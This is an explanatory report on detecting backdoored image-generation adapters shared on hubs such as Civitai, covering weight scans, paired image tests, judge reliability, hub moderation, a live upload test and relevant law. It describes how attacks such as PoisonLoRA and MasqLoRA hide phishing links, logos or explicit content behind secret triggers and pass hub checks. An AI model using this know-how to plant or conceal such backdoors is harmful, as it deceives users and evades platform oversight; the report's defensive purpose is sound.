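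SCOPE generates images only at this stage, from a short list of prompts, with and without the adapter. It discards prompts that give less consistent pictures with the adapter than without it. Among the rest, it favours prompts whose adapter pictures resemble those from other shortlisted prompts but differ from the base model's. The reviewer gets a prompt and sample pictures that should show what the adapter learned.

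To score the result, Qiu and colleagues measured the distance between these pictures and reference pictures of the adapter's true subject, where 0 is a perfect match. SCOPE averaged 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best rival that also received no information about the subject. In matched adapters, the distance rose from 0.129 when the keywords were readable names to 0.252 when they were random-looking strings, still below the team's 0.3 threshold for a match. The team also trained adapters to spread their changes over more directions. Only 4% of those that could still draw their subject escaped discovery.

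SCOPE's second stage is unsuitable if the suspected content is illegal to generate. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, April 2026) offers a method for such cases, called Gaussian probing. It starts the generator from random noise with the adapter loaded but no prompt, and records activity in the middle of the denoising network at each step. It averages the records from many noise samples and never decodes an image. A classifier then learns to distinguish kinds of adapter by their averages.

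The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen adapter of the kind sought scores higher than a randomly chosen adapter of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, Gaussian probing distinguished adult adapters from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.924. A classifier using the raw weights did almost as well, at 0.920, but it relied partly on the size of the weight changes, which tended to be larger in adult adapters. When the team rescaled every layer to the same size, the raw-weight classifier fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing reached 0.943.

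The team also tested adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material, which it accessed through authorised organisations. Gaussian probing identified all 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for Flux. These samples are small, and catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. The classifier also wrongly put about 4% of ordinary Flux adapters in this class.

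Africa and colleagues published a cheaper method in July that doesn't run the generator at all. It extracts the strongest output direction from each cross-attention matrix it examines. To see what this direction means, consider an adapter that has learned a single subject:

ΔW = γwaᵀ, so ΔWx = γ(a·x)w.

The input direction a determines when the adapter responds, and the output direction w is what it adds to the calculation. Changing the keyword changes a, and rescaling the adapter changes γ, but w stays roughly the same as long as the adapter draws the same subject. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method collects the directions from 16 matrices into a list of 12,480 numbers, from which a simple classifier learns to recognise subjects.

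The test used 957 harmless adapters in seven categories, including birds, textures and faces. The average AUROC was 0.976, close to the 0.986 of Gaussian probing on the same adapters, and combining the two methods raised it to at least 0.993. To avoid unlawful material, Africa and colleagues used the apparent age of faces in ordinary synthetic portraits as a substitute for the content that hubs need to find. The classifier recognised age groups with an AUROC of 0.993 and made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects. This doesn't show how well the classifier would work on the real material, as they warn. The method also ignores changes to the text encoder, which half of the 13,224 adapters with detailed training records in their survey had.

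### Does the main purpose reveal a hidden one?

A backdoor trigger usually doesn't produce an adapter's strongest response. For example, suppose an adapter has two independent input directions, one of strength 10 for an advertised watercolour style and one of strength 3 for a backdoor. The word "watercolour" matches the style direction at 0.6, so its response is 10 × 0.6 = 6. The trigger matches the backdoor direction at 0.9, so its response is 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. An ordinary word might have a response of 0.3.

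A scan of the whole vocabulary can find the trigger, because 2.7 is well above 0.3. A method that checks just the strongest direction finds only the watercolour style.

SCOPE uses two directions, but its image stage favours pictures that resemble those from the other shortlisted prompts. This helps it find the main subject, but it may also discard the one prompt that reveals a backdoor because that prompt's pictures differ from the rest. Qiu and colleagues say that SCOPE looks for one dominant subject rather than listing everything an adapter can draw, and that an unsuccessful search doesn't show that an adapter is harmless.

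Gaussian probing uses no prompt, so the trigger never enters the model, and a backdoor that responds only to its trigger should leave little trace in the averages. Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claims to adapters trained directly on the content in question.

Africa and colleagues report more encouraging results. They trained 60 adapters to learn the age of a face only in connection with a particular keyword. The output directions still predicted the age group with an average AUROC of 0.83. They compare this with a "chance floor" of 0.33, but that is the accuracy of guessing among three groups. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the result is good but less dramatic than they suggest. The AUROC was 0.96 for the easiest group and only 0.68 for the hardest.

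In another test, they mixed faces into the training pictures of adapters for other subjects. The classifier detected the faces with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88 when they made up only 5 to 10% of the pictures. A secondary subject can therefore detectably change even the strongest direction.

However, the classifier had been trained to detect specific content. When Africa and colleagues searched for anything unusual without specifying a subject, they identified the face adapters no better than chance. A hub could train a classifier to detect a few kinds of forbidden content, but that classifier would miss a phishing link or a brand's logo. These experiments also did not include MasqLoRA or PoisonLoRA, in which the strongest direction may come from a fully trained style or subject instead of the backdoor.

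### The methods side by side

| Method | What the tester needs | What it finds | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenScanner | Base model and harmless adapters | Likely backdoors and candidate trigger words | 840 backdoored and 840 public adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5; small tests on two transformer models |
| PEFTGuard | Harmless and backdoored adapters for training | Adapters similar to known backdoored ones | Language-model adapters; PoisonLoRA adapters, 100 per test |
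| Word-pair probing | Base model and a list of likely words | Phrases whose meaning the adapter has changed | A demonstration with MasqLoRA; no error rates |
| SCOPE | Base model and permission to generate images | A prompt and pictures showing the main subject | Adapters for people, characters and styles on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL |
| Gaussian probing | Base model, a graphics processor and labelled adapters | Adapters trained directly on a known kind of content | Research and public adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux |
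| Leading output directions | Labelled adapters for the same base model | Subjects that the classifier has learned to recognise | Harmless adapters made for the study on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Flux |

TokenScanner is the best-supported choice in the table for detecting a backdoor whose trigger and target are unknown. The last three methods are better for checking whether an adapter's main subject matches its page.

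The evidence for all six methods doesn't cover merged adapters, and TokenScanner's ratio could be misleading for them. Suppose somebody adds together four adapters with different keywords, and each keyword raises five related tokens to a score of 10. The top twenty tokens then have equal scores, so the ratio is 0.25, the lowest possible value, even if one of the four keywords is a trigger. The trigger would still be among the top twenty tokens. Someone vetting a merged adapter should therefore read further down the word list, whatever the verdict, and scan the parent adapters separately if they are available.

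## Testing a file by generating images

A weight scan produces a list of suspicious words, but finding out what those words do requires generating images. Image tests need no special detector and work on any file the user's software can load. However, they reveal only the behavior that the chosen prompts trigger.

### The paired test

The tester generates every picture twice, once with the file and once without it, and changes nothing else. For the picture without the file, the tester removes an adapter or embedding but keeps the same checkpoint, or replaces a full checkpoint with its parent model. Qiu and colleagues compare images this way, with five seeds per prompt.

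1. Copy the set-up in which the file will run, including the checkpoint, sampler, number of steps, scale factor, image size and negative prompt.
2. Write the prompts, and decide in advance what will count as a hit.
3. Generate each prompt with and without the file, using the same seeds.
4. Run a classifier on every picture separately.
5. Have a person compare the pairs without knowing which picture came from the file, starting with those whose scores differ most.
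6. Repeat anything suspicious with new seeds, then remove one word at a time to find the part of the prompt that causes it.

The two pictures in a pair will look different because a working adapter changes them. If the adapter's page describes an oil-painting style, reviewers should expect a painting instead of a photograph, but not a web address in the corner. Mixing in some pairs made entirely with a harmless adapter shows reviewers how much variation is normal. When Chen and colleagues did this in their rating study, people scored even these pairs 8.13 out of 10 for similarity of style.

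If the software blanks out pictures that its safety filter blocks, the tester should count the blanks as hits.

### Choosing the prompts

The first prompts should cover the advertised uses, with and without the activation word. The next group should add common adjectives to the activation word, because Lyu and colleagues build their object triggers that way ("cool car"). It should also include the quality phrases that people add out of habit.

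Test prompts should also include words that a particular audience would use. Chen and colleagues imagine triggers such as "rare weapon" for an adapter in the style of a video game and "4K render" for one that draws buildings. The captions recorded in the file's header are another source of test words, since Chen and colleagues expect attackers to leave many of their training tags there, sometimes slightly altered.

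Any word that a weight scan flagged needs testing alone, with the activation word, at the start of a prompt, and in the middle of a prompt. Testing five flagged words in these four arrangements, with five seeds per arrangement, takes 100 images with the file and 100 without it.

Finally, a tester can run a few hundred ordinary prompts to measure how often unwanted content appears by accident. Prompts from real users are best for this. Chen and colleagues used captions of everyday photographs, which contain few of the style and quality words found in real prompts.

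### How many pictures are enough

If the prompt contains the trigger and the trigger works 80% of the time, there is a 20% chance that one picture won't show the backdoor. The chance that neither of two pictures shows it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so two pictures have a 96% chance of revealing it. In general, if a backdoor has success rate p, the chance that n pictures reveal it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to some of the success rates reported earlier.

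| Backdoor and prompt | Success rate | Pictures needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit content behind "high-quality" | About 80% | 2 |
| BadT2I, when another team repeated it | 47.5% | 5 |
| Bloody content in a line-art adapter, key plus activation word | 28% | 10 |
| Phishing link, trigger without the activation word | 10.8% | 27 |

Five pictures per phrase is a reasonable compromise. They would almost certainly expose the first backdoor and have an 81% chance of exposing the third, but only a 44% chance of exposing the last. Also testing each phrase with the activation word largely makes up for that low chance, because the same link appeared in nearly every picture when the word was included.

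The test needs more pictures if the judge is imperfect. If the judge recognises 86% of explicit pictures, a backdoor that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed only 69% of the time. Two pictures then reveal the backdoor with 90% probability instead of 96%, and a third raises the probability to 97%.

Suppose 300 ordinary prompts produce nothing suspicious. If the accidental activation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean pictures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean pictures.

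This calculation requires 300 different prompts. Thirty prompts with ten seeds each also give 300 pictures, but if an ordinary word triggers the backdoor, it will tend to do so in all ten pictures made from a prompt containing it. With only 30 prompts, up to about 10% of ordinary prompts could contain such a word without the tester noticing. Chen and colleagues' standard test has this limitation because its 500 pictures come from 50 captions.

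The 1% limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a trigger that nobody tried. An adapter with a secret trigger could pass 300 ordinary prompts, or 30,000, and still generate the hidden content whenever somebody types the trigger.

For content that also appears without the file, such as a famous logo, the tester should count the pairs in which only one picture shows it. Suppose that in 50 pairs, the logo appears only with the file in 12 and only without it in 2. If the file made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. That would be good evidence of an effect if the tester had chosen a single phrase in advance. But a tester who tries 100 phrases should expect about one such result by chance, which is why step 6 uses new seeds.

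False alarms add up in the same way. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of pictures will raise about 40 false alarms across 1,000 phrases with two pictures each. If its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag both pictures for fewer than one phrase on average.

### Why a blind search fails

A tester who suspects no particular words might consider trying everything. The speed can be estimated from Chen and colleagues' own trigger search, which ran for 200 rounds, with 20 prompts per round and ten pictures per prompt from each of two models. It generated up to 80,000 pictures in over 24 hours on one Nvidia A800, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly one picture per second. The table assumes that speed and two pictures per prompt, all generated with the file loaded.

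| What the tester tries | Prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Five flagged words, with and without the activation word | 10 | 20 seconds |
| 1,000 adjectives with the activation word | 1,000 | 33 minutes |
| Every token in the vocabulary | 49,408 | 27 hours |
| Every ordered pair of tokens | 2.4 billion | 155 years |
| Every ordered sequence of three tokens | 121 trillion | 7.6 million years |

Testing each token on its own is feasible for one important file, but doing so for 10,000 adapters would take 31 years of computing. It could also miss a trigger phrase whose parts do nothing separately. Testing every pair of tokens is impractical even for a large company, because a thousand processors would need eight weeks for each file.

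Chen and colleagues tried to shorten the search with an evolutionary algorithm. It started with common words and words from the file's header, combined up to three at a time, and kept the prompts that scored best. A trigger should make the adapter draw the same target repeatedly, so a prompt scored well if the adapter's pictures resembled one another but differed from the base model's, while the base model's pictures stayed varied.

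The search found neither of the two triggers. For the phishing adapter, the best prompt was "recovery, beating, statistics", and one picture it produced contained a broken-up block of text resembling a web address. For the logo adapter, the best prompt produced people in casual street clothes. Chen and colleagues take both results as traces of the backdoor, but the second is weak evidence because street clothes are a normal thing to draw.

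They also report no search on a clean adapter, so we don't know what score would be suspicious. A clean adapter's pictures resemble one another and differ from the base model's too, because the adapter applies a consistent style. A weight scan is a much faster way to find words worth testing.

### Settings that change the result

Chen and colleagues ran one adapter with five samplers and measured how often the brand logo appeared without its trigger, using 100 pictures for each rate.

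| Sampler | Civitai | LibLib |
|---|---|---|
| Euler a | 10% | 16% |
| LMS | 24% | 27% |
| DPM++ | 23% | 26% |
| DDIM | 9% | 12% |
| Heun | 8% | 19% |

Differences of a few points mean little with 100 pictures. Chen and colleagues report 10% for Euler a on Civitai in one test and 7% in another, apparently with the same set-up. But LMS and DPM++ had the highest rates on both sites, which is unlikely to be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that some ways of removing noise let the logo leak more easily, but they did not test why.

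No sampler is best at exposing every backdoor. On LibLib, LMS leaked the logo most, but it produced the phishing link in 77% of triggered pictures, compared with 100% for DDIM.

How often the logo appears without its trigger also depends on the checkpoint. On Civitai, it did so in 7% of pictures on DreamShaper and in none on three other checkpoints. A tester using one of those three would have seen no stray logos in 100 pictures, even though the trigger still worked.

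The scale factor can have a larger effect. In some adapters, the phishing link hardly ever appeared at 0.8 but almost always did at 1.0. Testing only at the highest scale can also miss a backdoor. In an adapter for dreamlike landscapes, the success rate for bloody content fell from 82% at 1.4 to 6% at 1.5.

The first run should use the deployment settings, so that it shows what users will get. A second, smaller run with another sampler and scale factors of about 1.0 and 1.2 gives a hidden behaviour more chances to appear. If users can choose their own settings, the second run matters as much as the first.

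### How far to trust an automatic judge

Most tests depend on a classifier because looking through thousands of pictures is tedious. Chen and colleagues' study used NudeNet, a free program that detects exposed body parts, and it missed about 14% of the sexual pictures. NudeNet's performance in other tests on generated pictures ranged from similar to far worse.

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (2025) found that NudeNet missed between 4.4% and 14.4% of nude pictures, while Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker missed at most 6%. NudeNet often failed when the picture was of low quality or the body parts were small. Pictures deteriorate at high scale factors, so a falling hit rate in those tests may mean that the detector is missing content that the file still produces.

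*Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) manually reviewed a nudity detector's results on pictures chosen because the nudity was easy to see. The detector's overall accuracy was still only 68 to 73%, and its miss rate on simple generated pictures was 11.94%.

The worst results come from *RISE* (2026), which tests ways to bypass the safeguards of current image generators. Human reviewers labelled 22 of 87 pictures from Google's Nano Banana 2 as nude.

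| Judge | Nude pictures found | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91% | 56% |
| InternVL2 | 95% | 29% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 77% | 28% |
| Q16 | 9% | 22% |
| NudeNet | 5% | 17% |

NudeNet's 5% corresponds to one picture out of 22. The much higher score of InternVL2, a vision-language model, is less impressive when compared with a judge that flagged all 87 pictures, which would find 100% and be correct 25% of the time. The sample is small, and pictures that slip past a commercial generator's safeguards are probably more borderline than those from a backdoored adapter. Q16 was also poorly suited to this test. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that its makers trained it to recognise inappropriate content in general rather than nudity.

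That paper also raised NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to reduce false alarms. This suits a comparison of methods, but a low threshold is better for vetting a file, because a person will check the alarms anyway. A low threshold is easier to set with a classifier that has several levels. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses one from the image company Freepik that sorts pictures into neutral, low, medium and high, and describes it as the most accurate public detector on synthetic pictures.

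Newer vision-language models also give conflicting results. In *ReVision* (2026), three of them flagged nudity in 59%, 74% and 98% of the pictures generated from prompts for it. Many of the prompts for male nudity had produced a clothed or partly clothed man, so the highest figure isn't necessarily the best. GPT-4o also refused to answer for 41 of 800 pictures, and 40 of those 41 showed public figures. A tester should have a person check the refused pictures instead of counting them as clean.

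Violence has had less attention. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found a correlation of 0.943 between GPT-4o's and Q16's violence scores. But it compared scores across models and settings, so the two could agree on which model produces more violent images and still misclassify individual images.

### Paintings, drawings and grids

Many shared adapters imitate an art style, and these classifiers are known to handle style poorly. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested older classifiers on about 10,000 labelled pictures using the F1 score, which accounts for both missed pictures and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For sexual content, NudeNet's score fell from 0.650 on real photographs to 0.596 on AI-generated pictures, and Stable Diffusion's filter fell from 0.833 to 0.727. For violence, Q16 fell from 0.693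 to 0.612, and even GPT-4V, which scored best overall, fell from 0.774 to 0.712.

To find out why, they turned photographs that the classifiers had correctly flagged as unsafe into oil paintings, applying the style at increasing strength. The classifiers generally labelled the pictures safe more often as the style got stronger. Only 17 photographs and their variations remained after checking, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but doesn't reliably measure its size.

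In a paired test, the classifier's errors may therefore not cancel out. If an oil-painting adapter turns a nude photograph into a nude painting, the classifier may flag the picture made without the adapter and pass the one made with it. The adapter would then look safer than the base model. A harmless adapter in a similar style is a fairer comparison, and a person should look at some of the pictures the classifier passed.

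Arranging several pictures in a grid had the same effect as a painted style, so the classifier has to be run on each picture separately, even though contact sheets are convenient for people.

A nudity classifier also won't detect a logo or a phishing link. To find the link, Chen and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the part of the image where they expected it. A tester who doesn't know the link's address or where it will appear can run the software on whole images and look for text that recurs across unrelated scenes.

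Human labels are imperfect too. Two members of Qu's team labelled each picture, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Borderline cases probably cause most of the difficulty, so it helps to agree on examples of what counts before anybody sees the results.

### Protecting the people who look

A test for explicit or violent content should run on the tester's own machine, because online services often forbid such content, and access should be limited to those who need it. Chen and colleagues left the explicit and bloody pictures out of what they showed participants in their rating study, which an ethics board had approved. Qu and colleagues labelled their pictures themselves so that nobody else had to see them.

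The classifier can sort the pictures first, and reviewers can then open the flagged ones small, blurred and in greyscale. Reviewers should be adults who have agreed to the work and can stop at any time. The sample-size calculation also reduces the number of pictures they need to see. If a phrase produces gore in its first two pictures but in neither comparison picture, two more pairs with new seeds are enough to confirm it. Measuring the success rate to the nearest percent would take hundreds of pictures and wouldn't change the decision to reject the file.

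Adapters that reproduce a real person's face need extra care. A tester has no good reason to generate nude pictures of an identifiable person, and doing so may be illegal in some places. Prompts for clothed portraits can show whether such an adapter adds nudity unasked, and the tester should stop at the first sign that it does.

### When the tester must not generate anything

Testers must never generate images to check whether a file can produce child sexual abuse material. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that in several jurisdictions, including the United States, even attempting to generate such material is unlawful, whatever the purpose or outcome. If the file's page, its header captions or the words from a weight scan suggest that it can produce such material, the tester must not load the file to check. Only an examination that produces no images, such as Gaussian probing, is suitable,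 and a specialist organisation with legal authority should carry it out.

The same rule affects tests for adult content. An automated list of common words will include words for children, and an adapter with a hidden explicit function could respond to them with sexual images of children. The tester must remove all such words before the first run. Blindly searching the whole vocabulary is therefore legally dangerous as well as slow.

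Gaussian probing can't rule out a backdoor that activates only on a trigger, but the weights may still reveal the target of some backdoors. MasqLoRA moves the trigger's text vector close to the target word's, so a program could list the ordinary words nearest to the vector of a flagged phrase. For PoisonLoRA's secret keys, it could compare the outputs of the key and value matrices instead. If the nearest words are explicit, that is reason enough to reject the file without generating an image. This check follows from how the two attacks work, but neither team tested it, and a list of harmless words wouldn't show that the file is safe.

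## What hubs check, what the law requires, and what happens after removal

A hub decides what its users may download, usually by checking the pictures and text around a file instead of its weights. According to Qiu and colleagues, moderation on these sites still relies heavily on descriptions, tags, activation words and sample images, all of which the uploader supplies.

### What the hubs look at

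Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes how the site's checks developed. At the start of 2025, Civitai used text patterns covering 18,000 concepts and their variations, and a prompt filter from OpenAI. In March it added a vision-language model that examines generated pictures. In May it launched Knights of New Order, a game in which users now submit millions of picture ratings a month.

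By November 2025, Civitai was scanning prompts, model descriptions, comments and usernames, and classifying both generated and uploaded pictures. It also checked for celebrities and other real people, and used detection from the child-protection organisation Thorn to find child sexual abuse material. The article doesn't mention Civitai inspecting a model's weights.

Civitai and LibLib also compare file hashes, but Chen and colleagues found that this was meant to stop reposting, not to protect users. Civitai tightened the check in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the site's weekly announcements. Civitai now refuses to publish a file that is already live on another creator's page and unpublishes any copies it finds when scanning files. Hugging Face's published scans check for malicious code, not for the images a model generates.

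| What a hub examines | What it can catch | How a backdoor can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Preview pictures | Openly explicit or violent previews | The uploader makes the previews without the trigger |
| Title, description and tags | Forbidden subjects that the uploader mentions | The uploader doesn't mention the target |
| File hash | Exact copies of known files | Any change to the weights produces a new hash |
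| Prompts in the hub's own generator | Forbidden words | A secret key contains no forbidden word |
| Pictures from the hub's own generator | Visible forbidden content | Logos and links may not count as forbidden |
| Reviews and reports | Anything that users notice and complain about | Someone who bought a secret key has no reason to complain |

The check in the fifth row is the most promising for explicit targets, because the hidden content has to become visible when somebody uses it. But a hub can only check pictures that people generate or post on its site, not those they make at home.

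Two changes to Civitai's training service affect how far a "trained on Civitai" label can be trusted. In October 2026, the site stopped checking the captions of training pictures and now checks only the activation word. An undisclosed trigger word is more likely to be in the captions, since uploaders expect everyone to read the activation word. In November, the new version of the service added an option to publish the training pictures with the model. If the uploader does so, reviewers can look for captions that don't match their pictures, which is far better evidence than the label.

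Civitai also redesigned its review pages in November, so users can now view only the reviews that don't recommend a model. Someone vetting an adapter should read those first. Complaints that include the prompt and seed are the most useful.

### Why Civitai changed its rules

Most of Civitai's major rule changes in 2025 followed pressure from payment companies. In the spring, the site banned depictions of self-harm and several kinds of adult content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. It also stopped users from earning money with content showing real people and made such content harder to find.

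These changes didn't satisfy the payment company. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site had to pause card payments from 23 May. Civitai then banned all models and images of real people. It called the ban a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment partners, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, and also cited new regulation in the United States and Europe. In its own notice, Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let some of these models return.

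Other hubs faced the same pressure. Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports.

Civitai next opened Civitai Green, a safe-for-work site, in late 2025. The new site had its own currency and could take ordinary card payments through Stripe, while civitai.com kept the mature content. In April 2026, civitai.com became the safe-for-work site and mature content moved to civitai.red, largely because of payment companies, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*.

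A model can appear on both civitai.com and civitai.red. Since November 2026, its owner has been able to give it a different title, description and cover on each site, but the files, reviews and download count are shared. Civitai checks the civitai.com page for mature content. The civitai.red page may therefore describe uses that the civitai.com page leaves out, so someone who finds an adapter on civitai.com should look at both.

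The payment companies objected to content that anyone could see on the site. Their pressure gave Civitai a strong reason to get better at classifying pictures and text, but much less reason to look for functions hidden in a model that don't show up in either.

### The live test on Civitai and LibLib

Chen and colleagues tested the upload checks by uploading adapters with PoisonLoRA backdoors to Civitai and LibLib. Neither site flagged any of them. The researchers then used the sites' own generators to make 100 pictures for each setting.

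The backdoors worked on the hubs' computers as well as in the laboratory. On Civitai, across five adapters, the phishing link appeared in 85 to 100% of triggered pictures and the brand logo in 96 to 100%. On LibLib, with the DreamShaper checkpoint, the link appeared in 88% and the logo in 100%.

The team reported its findings to both hubs twice, with examples. Both acknowledged the report, but neither gave details of a planned fix.

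The test has three important limits:

- **The uploads were private.** Only the researchers could use them, so no other user could complain. A hub may also examine a public page more closely than a private file.
- **The targets were a logo and a link.** A picture filter has no obvious reason to block a sports logo, so the result doesn't show that gore or nudity would get through.
- **The researchers deleted the files straight after the tests.** They make no claim about what a later scan, a moderator's review or a user's report would have found.

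According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeded "without being detected by the platforms". This is accurate, but the test established only that uploading a file and generating pictures with it did not trigger an alarm. It didn't measure how long a public backdoored adapter would remain available.

The paper also reports that "benign-looking variants" of popular adapters gained more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. These were different files from the private uploads, and "benign-looking" is misleading because they really were benign. According to one figure caption, the adapter whose downloads rose by more than 100 was harmless, and another caption confirms that all the malicious uploads to Civitai were private.

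The downloads show that an unknown uploader can quickly find users for a variant of a popular adapter, but not that anyone outside the team downloaded a backdoor.

### What studies of public files have found

The largest study that Qiu and colleagues cite flagged 15.27% of 221,304 Civitai files as targeting real people. Such files were often easy to spot, because an adapter for a celebrity's face attracts users by naming the celebrity. A search of titles and tags can find an adapter whose page includes the name, but it would miss a backdoor.

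An earlier study, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, collected records of 87,000 models and two million images. Sexual content and deepfakes made up a significant share, and the two often overlapped. Sexual models and images got significantly more engagement than others, and creators of abusive content were more central in the site's social network. This matters for vetting because popularity and good connections are among the things that reassure users.

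The records predate the 2025 bans, so they are a poor guide to what Civitai hosts now. They also cover only what uploaders and users made visible, so the number of concealed backdoors is unknown.

The published attacks don't show whether criminals are distributing backdoored image adapters, because researchers made those adapters themselves. The malware cases on Hugging Face don't show it either, since none involved a backdoor in an image model's weights.

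A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that backdoored files are rare. Users tend to delete odd pictures, an unexpected logo in an image looks like an accident, and people who buy the secret key to a backdoor want it to stay secret. Hubs that don't examine weights won't find the backdoor at upload, and if they remove the file later, they may say only that it broke their content rules.

The samples are also too small to rule out many undiscovered cases. Even if all 840 popular public adapters in the TokenScanner test were clean, including the 92 it flagged, the true rate among similar adapters could still be as high as 3/840, or about 0.36%, by the rule of three. At that rate, the roughly 320,000 models published on Civitai in 2024 would include more than 1,100 affected files. The real number could also be zero, and popular adapters are not a random sample.

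A proper search is feasible, since TokenScanner could scan 320,000 adapters in about 13 days on one machine, though it would also flag about 35,000 harmless ones for further testing.

### Editing adapters before release

A hub could change a risky adapter instead of rejecting it. *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a service that removes an adapter's ability to draw certain things before the hub publishes it. Several of the same researchers later made PoisonLoRA.

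LoRAShield is designed for honest uploaders who worry about misuse. Someone might publish an adapter of their own face for portraits, for example, and want to stop strangers from making nude pictures with it. The process has four steps:

1. The owner names the unwanted concept, such as nudity.
2. A language model suggests related words and words with the opposite meaning.
3. The program edits the adapter's cross-attention changes so that the unwanted words produce the same response as the harmless ones.
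4. It compresses the result back into an adapter of the original rank.

If c_bad and c_safe are the text vectors for an unwanted and a harmless phrase, ΔW is the adapter's original change and ΔW′ the edited one, the program makes

‖(W + αΔW′)c_bad − (W + αΔW)c_safe‖²

small. A second term, ‖ΔW′ − ΔW‖², keeps the edited adapter close to the original. PoisonLoRA's secret-key attack uses nearly the same calculation in the opposite direction, making a harmless-looking string act like a forbidden word.

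The program also tests each edit against small unfavourable changes to the weights. This is meant to extend the protection to synonyms that nobody listed.

The main test measured nudity with NudeNet for two style adapters on three checkpoints. Lower scores are better.

| Checkpoint | 3D style: before | 3D style: after | Pixel art: before | Pixel art: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
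| DreamShaper | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Realistic Vision | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The edited adapters still followed ordinary prompts about as well as before. NudeNet's weaknesses make the exact scores uncertain, especially for pixel art, but the team checked the images and found that many of the remaining detections were false positives.

The evidence for blocking bloody content is weaker. The team tested it on adapters for portraits of a cat and a politician, using CLIP to score how closely the pictures matched the forbidden concept. The score for the cat adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 14.13 to 12.57, and the paper doesn't report how many pictures still showed blood.

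An attacker might try to restore the blocked content by adding other adapters. When the team added one designed to change people's clothes, the protected adapter's nudity score rose from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.70 for the unprotected version. Later combinations are weaker evidence because there was little nudity to block. After the team added adapters for clothes, poses and celebrities, even the unprotected version scored 0.10 or lower.

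Editing took about 14 seconds per adapter. At that speed, one graphics processor would edit 100,000 adapters in about 16 days, which is feasible for a large hub.

LoRAShield doesn't address hidden triggers, and its experiments didn't include any. It relies on the uploader to name honestly what to block, but an attacker who planted a logo would not ask the hub to remove it. A hub could block nudity and gore in every adapter without asking the uploader, but it can't list every possible logo and web address.

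LoRAShield's effect on a backdoor that produces explicit images would probably depend on how the backdoor works. With MasqLoRA, the trigger's text vector is close to the target word's, so LoRAShield might disable the backdoor by accident. A PoisonLoRA secret key has its own vector, which may be far from that of any explicit word. LoRAShield edits the response to explicit words and is designed to leave everything else unchanged, so it could preserve the key's function along with the advertised style.

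Editing also changes the file's hash. A hub that edited files would need to publish the hashes of both versions and explain why they differ. Otherwise, a user who compared the download with the creator's original would see a mismatch and suspect tampering.

### What the law covers

Laws on AI-generated images mostly cover pictures that people publish, or generators made for a particular illegal purpose, and a concealed backdoor doesn't fit neatly into either category.

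The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, websites that host user content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The Act's removal duty helps the person in a picture, whether or not a backdoor produced it, but the duty doesn't extend to the adapter. If an adapter adds nudity to portraits of a real person, that person can demand the removal of each published image, even though the adapter can stay online. The Act also doesn't require an uploader to disclose what else an adapter can draw.

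The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the images are artificial. These rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the marking, so a hub should check which deadline applies to it.

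Labeling a picture as AI-generated would not reveal a backdoor in the model that made it. A picture with a phishing link in the corner could be correctly labeled and still deceive viewers.

British proposals come closer to regulating the file itself. In February 2025, the UK government proposed making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse material. It put the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill. In November 2025, it also proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can generate this material. Hubs with British users need to check the final wording and when each part takes effect.

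An offence of this kind could apply to an adapter with a hidden function of that sort, because the adapter still has that purpose even if it is concealed. It could be hard to apply to someone who merged the adapter into another file without knowing what the adapter contained. It would not cover hidden functions that produce a logo, a phishing link or violent pictures of adults.

Suriyakumar and colleagues cite 67,000 reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These figures count reports of material rather than the number of models.

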